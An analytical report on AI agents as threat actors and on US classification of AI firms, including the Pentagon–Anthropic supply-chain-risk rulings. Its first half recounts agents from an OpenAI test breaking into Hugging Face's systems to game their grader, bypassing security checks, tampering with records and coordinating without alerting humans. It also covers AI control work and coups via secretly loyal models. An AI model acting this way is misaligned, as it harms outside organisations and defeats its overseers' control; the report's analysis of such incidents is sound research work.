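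Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches by their own agents. Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations during tests that the company had misconfigured. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, relaying an October article in Fortune, puts the number of such incidents across the leading laboratories at more than 100. These incidents may not all involve the same kind of intent. A model in a badly configured test might attack a real company because it takes the company for part of the exercise, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not make that mistake.

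### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI let three outside investigators examine what its agents had written. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the models wrote out before acting. Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

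Mistakes in the test made many of the agents' exercises impossible to solve by the permitted method. The agents had found another way to produce the right answers, but believed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. OpenAI hadn't set up any such transcript check.

The investigators used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

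| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
| Looking for whatever might turn up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

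The list doesn't include harming Hugging Face. The company's own investigators reached a slightly different conclusion, that the intruder was after the test's solutions. They could see what the agents did on the company's systems but not the reasoning behind it. In both accounts, the company was a means to an end. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

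But the agents often recognised that they were doing something they shouldn't. One wrote that the user had authorised only the test's own server. Another declined to take part because the activity was malicious, and a third decided against shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed it as social engineering (tricking people into giving access). Such scruples rarely made much difference. Of 533 agents active on the main message board during the attack, more than 90% joined in. A few considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

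This evidence is unusually direct, but it has serious weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts, and they can't rule out that it misled them. They also had no time to check the classification of motives in detail. Finally, the reasoning that a model writes down may not be what produced its behaviour.

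### Three sets of intentions

| Whose intent | Espionage campaign, 2025 | Hugging Face breach, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | To sell a general-purpose model that refuses to attack | To measure hacking skill in isolation |
| Whoever gave the task | To steal information | At first, to have the exercises solved by a permitted method; later, when other agents gave assignments, to learn how to cheat |
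| Model | To do what looked like defensive testing | To pass the test, despite signs that the break-in was out of bounds |

In the first case, only one row lists a hostile actor. In the second, OpenAI developed the agents and set the original task, and it did not wish to harm Hugging Face in either role. The agents then began giving each other work. One coordinated hundreds of others, and the investigators note that some may have treated its requests as instructions because OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain situations. The source of such an instruction was another copy of the model rather than a person.

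OpenAI did influence the agents' aims in one way that it may not have noticed. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined the scoring, as Financiarul reports. An agent that admitted defeat got the same failing mark as one caught cheating. Suppose that a pass is worth 1 and a fail 0. On an impossible exercise, honesty is worth 0. If q is the chance that cheating goes undetected, cheating is worth q, so it never does worse than honesty. A penalty for being caught changes this:

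Value of cheating = q − (1 − q) × penalty

With a penalty of 4, cheating is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80% chance of working. Knox thinks the missing penalty was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour. Similarly, a bank that pays its staff for every account they open, and doesn't punish those it catches inventing customers, makes fraud more likely without intending it. The bank can fix the problem without knowing what its staff were thinking.

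The scoring explains an attempt to cheat better than it explains an attack on an outsider. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* adds that such attacks are more likely when the test doesn't count harm to others.

### A definition that can be tested

People may reasonably doubt that the everyday phrases "trying to" and "a means to an end" apply to software. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner defined intention more exactly in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would have had no reason to prefer that action had the outcome been certain to happen anyway. The full definition also covers combinations of outcomes and cases where the agent is unsure what will follow.

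Suppose an agent is given an exercise it cannot pass without breaking into a company's systems. It values passing at 10 and the effort of breaking in at −1. The break-in would get it a file that gives it a 60% chance of passing, and would leave the company with an expensive clean-up. The agent is indifferent to the clean-up, so breaking in is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to it.

| | Break in | Stay out |
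|---|---|---|
| As things are | 5 | 0 |
| If the agent would get the file anyway | 5 | 6 |
| If the company would face the clean-up anyway | 5 | 0 |

If the file is certain to arrive anyway, the agent does better by staying out, so it intended to get the file. If the clean-up is certain anyway, the agent still breaks in, so it didn't intend the clean-up. A saboteur who cared only about the company's losses would do the opposite in each case. The definition can therefore distinguish two attackers whose actual break-ins are identical, which is necessary for a threat model that relies on intent.

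It also suggests an experiment, in which researchers would give OpenAI's agents the details of the grading and see whether they still attacked. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, develops a related definition and shows how to infer intentions from behaviour in this way, by changing what an agent's action would achieve and seeing whether its choice changes. Wijk and colleagues could not try this on the model responsible for most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. The closest evidence in the record comes from a coordinating agent that hoped Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

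The answer depends on how the analyst describes the outcome. In the example, the agent intends to get the file, and the company is harmed as soon as an outsider reads it. If "the agent gets the file" and "the company loses a secret" are the same event, the agent intended a harm. If they are separate events, it intended only the first, since it would also have met its goal if the company had published the file. So Carreira can say that the agent wasn't trying to break things, while a lawyer for Hugging Face could say that it fully intended the intrusion, and both would have the facts right.

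A thermostat is a problem for this approach too. It would not switch on the heating if the room were going to be warm anyway, so on a generous reading it intends to warm the room. The test can therefore show what a system's behaviour is directed at, but not whether the system understands anything or deserves blame. That may be enough for a defender, who mainly wants to know what the system will do next.

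### Neither an accident nor an adversary

If Hugging Face had to file the breach under one of NIST's types of threat source, the adversarial type would fit the agents' behaviour surprisingly well. The agents had considerable skill, sought particular information and, according to Wijk and colleagues, often looked for ways round automated security checks. That is close to NIST's description of moderate intent. But NIST's adversaries are people, groups, organisations and states, and the only organisation involved was OpenAI, which hadn't tried to exploit anything. An analyst who recorded OpenAI as the adversary would expect it to respond to threats or diplomacy, neither of which would have had much effect on the agents.

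The accidental type fits OpenAI better, since the company made mistakes and wanted no harm. But NIST wrote this category for an organisation's own users and administrators, and OpenAI was neither. The agents' conduct wasn't much like an accident either, because they kept working around the obstacles they met. An administrator who wipes the wrong disk by mistake doesn't look for another way to wipe it. Analysts would also have nowhere to record the agents' persistence, because they rate an accidental source only on how much it could disrupt.

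It is probably sensible to record the breach twice, as an attack on Hugging Face and as a containment failure at OpenAI. Better containment at OpenAI would cost less than stronger defences at every company the agents might have attacked.

### Whether an AI system can be a threat actor

Some security writers already count AI agents themselves as a source of threat. Infosecurity Magazine calls poorly contained agents "an emerging threat source". OpenAI's report is more conservative. It warns that threat actors may adopt groups of agents like these, and so reserves the term "threat actor" for the people who use them.

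Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had proposed a more systematic version in *AI Control* (2023). They asked developers to assume that a capable model might deliberately undermine its safeguards, then check whether the safeguards would hold. In their experiments, one team played the model and tried to get harmful code past the other.

The events of July 2026 strengthened the case for treating models this way. Agents joined an attack that many of them recognised as out of bounds, tampered with parts of their own records and coordinated on a scale that their developer hadn't noticed. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". A reader replied that a simpler explanation might be that the system was trying very hard to finish its task, and that communicating or hiding information happened to help.

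In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them from the UK's AI Security Institute, had warned against reading too much into this kind of evidence. They compared research on AI "scheming" with 1960s and 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers grew attached to their animals, collected striking anecdotes and saw sentences in what later looked largely like imitation of the trainers. The paper did not claim that the risk from AI was imaginary, but it found similar habits in AI research, including a reliance on anecdotes, too few control conditions and words such as "pretend" that assume what the researcher should be showing.

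Their criticism was aimed mostly at artificial tests, in which a researcher may have nudged the model towards misbehaving. Nobody staged the agents' entry into Hugging Face's systems, but the criticism does apply to some of the explanations for the agents' behaviour. Wijk and colleagues write of "altruism" among agents that risked failing their own exercises to help the others, but a model trained to cooperate might produce the same words and actions without anything like concern for its peers. The most vivid quotations also come from a selected group, the 1,200 agents that used the message board, which were at most about 6% of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. A comparison with agents that had solvable exercises would help to show whether the impossible ones caused the misbehaviour, as the investigators believe.

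One response to these disputes is to ignore intent and judge AI systems only by what they can do. Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe one form of this in *Safety Cases* (2024), where a developer argues that a system is safe because it is incapable of causing a catastrophe, regardless of its intent. Capability is easier to measure than motive, and the argument doesn't rely on a theory of the model's mind that could be wrong. For weak systems, this is probably the best approach.

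A rule based only on capability becomes less useful as systems improve. Once every leading model can break into a company, the rule puts them all in the same class, much as the broadest definitions of "threat" include every chemical plant. It also ignores the important difference between the agent that refused to attack Hugging Face and the ones that went ahead, because the agent that refused could presumably have done as much damage.

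A better replacement for intent is a system's propensity, meaning how often it does something harmful in a given situation. Evaluators can measure this without deciding whether the system intends anything. Suppose a firm runs 50,000 agents, 30% of them meet an impossible task, and one in 1,000 of those agents attacks an outsider. The firm should expect 15 attacks, and it can reduce that number by fixing the tasks as well as by changing the model.

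The calculation treats each agent as acting alone, but the agents at Hugging Face did not. The share of agents on the message board who were taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90% within hours of one agent finding a way to read the company's files. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for carrying on. An evaluator who had tested that agent by itself might have found nothing to worry about.

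## How governments classify private firms that hold dual-use AI

Governments that worry about an AI agent usually act on the company behind it, because the agent has no export licence, bank account or government contract to lose. Only some of the ways governments classify companies require evidence of hostility. Others depend on what a company does, what its customers do with its products, or who controls it. This difference mattered in 2026, when two American courts considered whether the Pentagon could call the AI developer Anthropic a national security risk. Neither court found that Anthropic had a bad motive, but only one thought this protected the company.

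### The roles a firm can play

| Role | Example | Usual government response |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of a dangerous capability | A developer whose model can find and exploit software flaws | Testing, reporting rules |
| Target of theft | A developer whose model weights a foreign spy wants | Warnings, help with security |
| Supplier | A company whose model runs on military networks | Vetting, contract terms, exclusion |
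| State proxy | A contractor that hacks for an intelligence service | Sanctions, criminal charges |
| Competitor | A firm that copies a foreign rival's model | Trade restrictions |
| Threat in its own right | A developer whose agents break into other companies, or whose leaders want to seize power | Investigation, penalties |

One firm can have several of these roles at once. In 2026 Anthropic owned a model that was very good at finding software flaws, accused Chinese competitors of copying its models, and supplied the Pentagon, which then treated the company as a danger. If two officials each knew only one of these roles, one would want to help protect the company from theft while the other would want to remove it from government networks as a suspect supplier.

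It can also be hard to tell a proxy from an independent business. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company. They alleged that Chinese security agencies paid the company between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, but also that it sometimes hacked on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer. An analyst who considered only what the Chinese state intended would have missed those cases.

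### Lists based on conduct, end use and ties

The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people. Exporters need a licence to send them specified American goods or technology. Officials can add a company if specific facts give them reasonable cause to believe that it has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. They don't have to show that it wanted to harm the United States. A committee can add names by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove them, so doubtful cases tend to stay on the list.

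In October 2019 the department listed SenseTime, Megvii and other Chinese makers of surveillance technology, saying they were implicated in repressing Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. In January 2025 it added Zhipu, a developer of language models, for helping to modernise China's armed forces through AI research. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis.

Some export rules depend on the end use instead. An exporter may need a licence to send certain equipment to a Chinese university if it knows the equipment is for a military project, even if the university isn't on any list. This approach suits dual-use goods in principle, because it lets harmless sales go ahead. It works less well for AI chips, since the same cluster can train a translation model one month and a targeting model the next, and the exporter will probably never find out.

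The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which Congress required in a 2021 defence law, is based mainly on companies' ties to China's military and defence industry. A company qualifies if the Chinese military owns or controls it, or if it contributes to the defence industry through "military-civil fusion", China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use. From June 2026, American law bars the Pentagon from signing contracts with listed companies.

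DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones, challenged its place on this list and lost in a federal district court in September 2025. The judge rejected some of the Pentagon's claims, including that the Chinese Communist Party controlled DJI, but found that the company's technology had substantial military uses. DJI pointed out that its policies prohibited military use, but this didn't help its case because soldiers in Ukraine were using its drones anyway.

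The phone maker Xiaomi had more success in 2021, when it challenged its place on an earlier version of the list. The Pentagon's evidence included a state award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's investments in 5G and AI. A judge found this evidence too weak and suspended the listing, and the Pentagon later removed the company.

Officials who list companies by their ties to the Chinese state have to predict what the state could make managers do, rather than guess what the managers want. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to assist with intelligence work. But it applies to food manufacturers as well as chip designers, so officials still need to know what a company makes to judge whether it is dangerous.

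### Companies that sell hacking tools

In November 2021 the Commerce Department added the Israeli company NSO Group to the Entity List. NSO sells governments Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone. The department said foreign governments had used tools from NSO and Candiru, another Israeli company, against journalists, activists, officials and embassy workers. NSO replied that its technology helped prevent terrorism and crime, and that it had ended contracts with customers who misused it.

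NSO's customers chose whom to spy on, so the company could say that it had never picked a target. The US Commerce Department didn't need to show otherwise, because it listed NSO for supplying the spyware.

Companies like these are also hard to classify for security analysts, who are used to sorting attackers into states and criminals. By 2021 Microsoft was calling them "private sector offensive actors", its term for legal businesses that make and sell cyberweapons to customers, who then choose the targets and operate the weapons. This definition doesn't mention what the seller hopes will happen.

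Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to deal with the spread and irresponsible use of commercial hacking tools. Its participants accept that police forces and security testers have lawful reasons to buy these tools. More than twenty states therefore backed a voluntary code of practice in 2025 under which governments should regulate the trade and consider vendors' conduct when they buy.

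Unlike NSO, most AI developers sell general-purpose models and try to stop customers from hacking with them. The difference is smaller when the customer is a military. In January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A foreign government might argue that this made the company a private sector offensive actor. That argument would be weak for a model that mostly writes programs and summarises documents, but stronger for one that can carry out most of an attack by itself.

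### Accusations of copying

Developers often train one model on the answers of another, a technique called distillation. Companies routinely do this with their own models, for example to make a smaller one that is cheaper to run. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from distilling their models to build competing ones.

In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that people linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions, partly by using intermediaries that hid the requests' origin. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so checking accounts one at a time might have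 revealed little.

Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, accounted for less than 1% of the total.

None of the three companies immediately answered reporters' requests for comment. DeepSeek had responded to earlier suspicions in material published with a *Nature* paper in September 2025. It said that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's output, although the web pages in its training data might have included some. Such accidental inclusion could have happened with almost any recent model, and DeepSeek's statement doesn't address what Anthropic alleged five months later. Anthropic said that it had matched account data to the companies and, in Moonshot's case, to senior staff, but outsiders can't check this without the underlying records.

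Anthropic argued that the copying was a security problem as well as a commercial one, because copied models could lack the original's safeguards and governments could use them for military purposes or mass surveillance. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic would also gain from tighter restrictions on its competitors. Whether a copied model is dangerous depends on what it can do and who gets to use it, and evaluators could assess both without proving how the firm trained it.

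### How Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

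In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance but gave up most of the others. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

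Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is too dangerous to use and the second that the government needs its product.

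Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth ordered the supply chain designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designations, dated 3 March, relied on two statutes. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and said, "I think we are very close here."

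### The government's case and the company's

In his assessment, Michael called Anthropic a "hostile party" and warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected to what he saw as Anthropic's demand for a role in operational decisions. At a meeting in December 2025, he said, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a particular operation.

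At a hearing in May, Sharon Swingle, a lawyer for the government, said that the company was in effect demanding "an operational veto" over lawful uses. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that she also said the software might contain restrictions the government didn't know about. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argued that a company is free to criticise the government or decline its business, but can't expect to become part of military systems and keep a "private veto" over lawful operations.

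There is a serious case for treating a developer as a risk even if it isn't hostile. A commander whose air defence system fails to respond is in the same danger whether the cause is a bug or the developer's principles. The principles may be harder to plan for, because the developer might apply them to a situation that nobody discussed when the contract was signed.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon can choose its own contractors, but argues that Hegseth passed over the ordinary ways to end a contract and used a law against sabotage to punish the company for its public statements and negotiating position. Anthropic also says it can't interfere with an operation, because once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company can't alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. Each new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test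 before use.

The government did not rebut this evidence and dropped the claim that Anthropic could alter a model already in use. It argued instead that a future version might contain sabotage. Tests can't rule that out, since nobody can try every possible request, but the same is true of any other developer's model. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in this respect and said the difference was trust. That is a strange reason to exclude a supplier, because a company planning to sabotage its model would have every reason to accept the Pentagon's terms and keep quiet.

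### An adversary or any person

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts because cases under one of the statutes go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions create the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" |
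| What the law protects | The Pentagon's national security systems | Information technology bought across the federal government |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation upheld, 25 September |

The most important difference between the statutes here is that section 3252 requires the government to identify a possible adversary, while under section 4713 a loyal American company can also create a risk. The words "any person" don't settle whether that company must intend harm, since a person who commits sabotage normally does. The judges had to decide what "manipulate" means to answer that question.

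### The rulings

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the designation under section 3252 and the wider bans. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. She wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The government appealed.

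On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), three judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* points out that this order did not contradict Lin's, because the judges said they weren't yet deciding whether the designation was lawful.

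Lin gave her final decision on 27 August and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had misread section 3252. She wrote that the statute is about covert acts and that a supplier doesn't become a potential adversary by asking questions or insisting on contract terms. The government had already conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for telling military contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic.

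The procedure was poor too. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, completed it instead. He did so one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the result. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found no evidence in the record that officials had considered milder measures, as the law requires.

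On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under section 4713 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the court had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the decision depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority held that training restrictions into Claude, as Anthropic does, can amount to manipulating it, in the neutral sense of skilfully arranging or controlling something. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might not work as expected.

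Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, quotes her view that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She interpreted "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously".

A park rule that no one may "smash, vandalise or otherwise alter" the benches illustrates what the judges disagreed about. A visitor who tightens a loose screw has altered a bench, but most people would say she hasn't broken the rule, because "smash" and "vandalise" show what kind of alteration it is meant to prevent. The statute's wording gives Henderson some further support, because Congress had no need to mention people who maliciously introduce an unwanted function if any change to a product's function is manipulation.

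The majority also has a good argument. Section 3252 was already law when Congress passed section 4713 in 2018, so Congress could have copied the word "adversary" from it. Congress chose broader language instead, and at least one of the acts it added, extracting data, can be innocent.

The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive during the same few weeks. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. The D.C. Circuit found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and the designation, because the Pentagon had tolerated the advocacy for years and acted only when the contract talks failed. If a company's intentions no longer matter, a judge who suspects abuse has to examine the official's intentions more closely.

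Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts seldom grant such requests. But Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant this one, because it has overturned three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

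### What follows if intent doesn't matter

The D.C. Circuit's reading lets the government act against a firm that intends no harm, but it covers almost every firm. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* suggests that an online software company could now count as a supply chain risk because it can cut off customers who don't pay, and an app developer because it can send out updates. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company would also count if it refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

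The government is unlikely to designate all these companies, so officials will have to choose among them. Henderson thought contractors would learn to avoid the label by accepting the Pentagon's demands.

The designation ends Anthropic's own contracts and bars other contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The majority doubted that the label did more damage than an ordinary termination for the same stated reasons would have, and noted that the company's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion. That may be fair for Anthropic, but a small supplier with one large customer might not survive the same designation.

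The Pentagon's real worry was that it depended on a supplier whose restrictions it disliked, and a narrower category would fit that worry better. A hospital that depended on the only company that services its scanners would look for a second company or write stricter terms into the contract, and it could do either without calling the first company a threat.

### When the firm decides who is safe

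While the Pentagon was deciding whether it could trust Anthropic, the company was choosing who could use its new model, Claude Mythos, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would deploy the model for defensive security work through Project Glasswing, whose partners included large technology companies and organisations that maintain widely used software. It briefed senior officials before it let outsiders use the model. Government partners later received access too, even though one government department had designated the company a risk. News reports that Lin cited said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy the model.

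OpenAI made a similar choice in September 2026. It rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its safety policy, the first of its models to reach that level. The generally available version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers and plans to widen access later.

The argument for such releases is that they give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have the same tool. The firm can choose identifiable organisations that have a lot to lose from misuse, so it doesn't have to judge their intentions. This is much easier than deciding whether an anonymous user who claims to be testing her own server is telling the truth.

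A firm that chooses who may use its AI is doing something very like export licensing, without the rules that bind a licensing office. The Entity List is public, its criteria are in the regulations, and a listed company can apply for removal. Someone the firm turns down may never learn why. She could be a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software that thousands of companies rely on, or work for a hospital in a country where the firm has no staff. Her systems have the same kinds of flaws as the chosen partners' systems, and attackers may target hers once the partners have fixed theirs.

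The developer's commercial interests may also lead it to prefer large customers, or to be slow to give access to a competitor whose software badly needs checking. A government could reduce these problems by publishing criteria for access and hearing appeals, though it might then be tempted to favour its own agencies and allies.

### Company leaders who might seize power

Under restricted release, the people who run the developer have more access to its AI than anyone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, lists leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials among those who might use advanced AI to seize power.

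Their argument starts from the fact that coups need help. A general who wants to overthrow a government must persuade soldiers to follow him and officials to keep working, and many plots fail because too few do. AI systems able to replace those people would remove this obstacle. The paper describes three ways it could happen:

- A leader could deploy AI systems that are loyal to him personally instead of to the law or the institution.
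- Someone who helps to build a system could give it a secret loyalty, which might spread to military and government systems made from it.
- A small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computers while its opponents had nothing comparable.

The main objection, at least for companies, is that a chief executive has no army. His data centres need electricity, his staff could go to the press, and the police could arrest him. A head of state already commands armed forces, and so looks like the more plausible danger. The dispute with the Pentagon seems to support this, since a few announcements by the president and his defence secretary put billions of dollars of the company's business at risk.

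Secret loyalties are the best answer to this objection. A company leader wouldn't need his own army if the state's army ran on AI systems that secretly obeyed him, and he could also conspire with officials who had the formal authority he lacked. But this assumes that the military depends on AI much more than it does today, and that the hidden loyalty survives every test. The third route also assumes that one developer gets far ahead of the others. If several stay close, each has the means and a strong motive to expose a rival's plot.

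Davidson and his co-authors recommend safeguards that would apply to all leaders, such as outside audits for secret loyalties, wider sharing of powerful capabilities and limits on what one person can order a system to do. They do not accuse any particular leader of planning a coup.

They also want developers to train their models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. A coup is illegal, so a contract for "all lawful uses" would allow that refusal. But in a crisis, the people giving the orders usually claim that their orders are lawful. A model can refuse them only if its developer has trained restrictions into it, and the D.C. Circuit has accepted such restrictions as grounds for calling the developer a supply chain risk.
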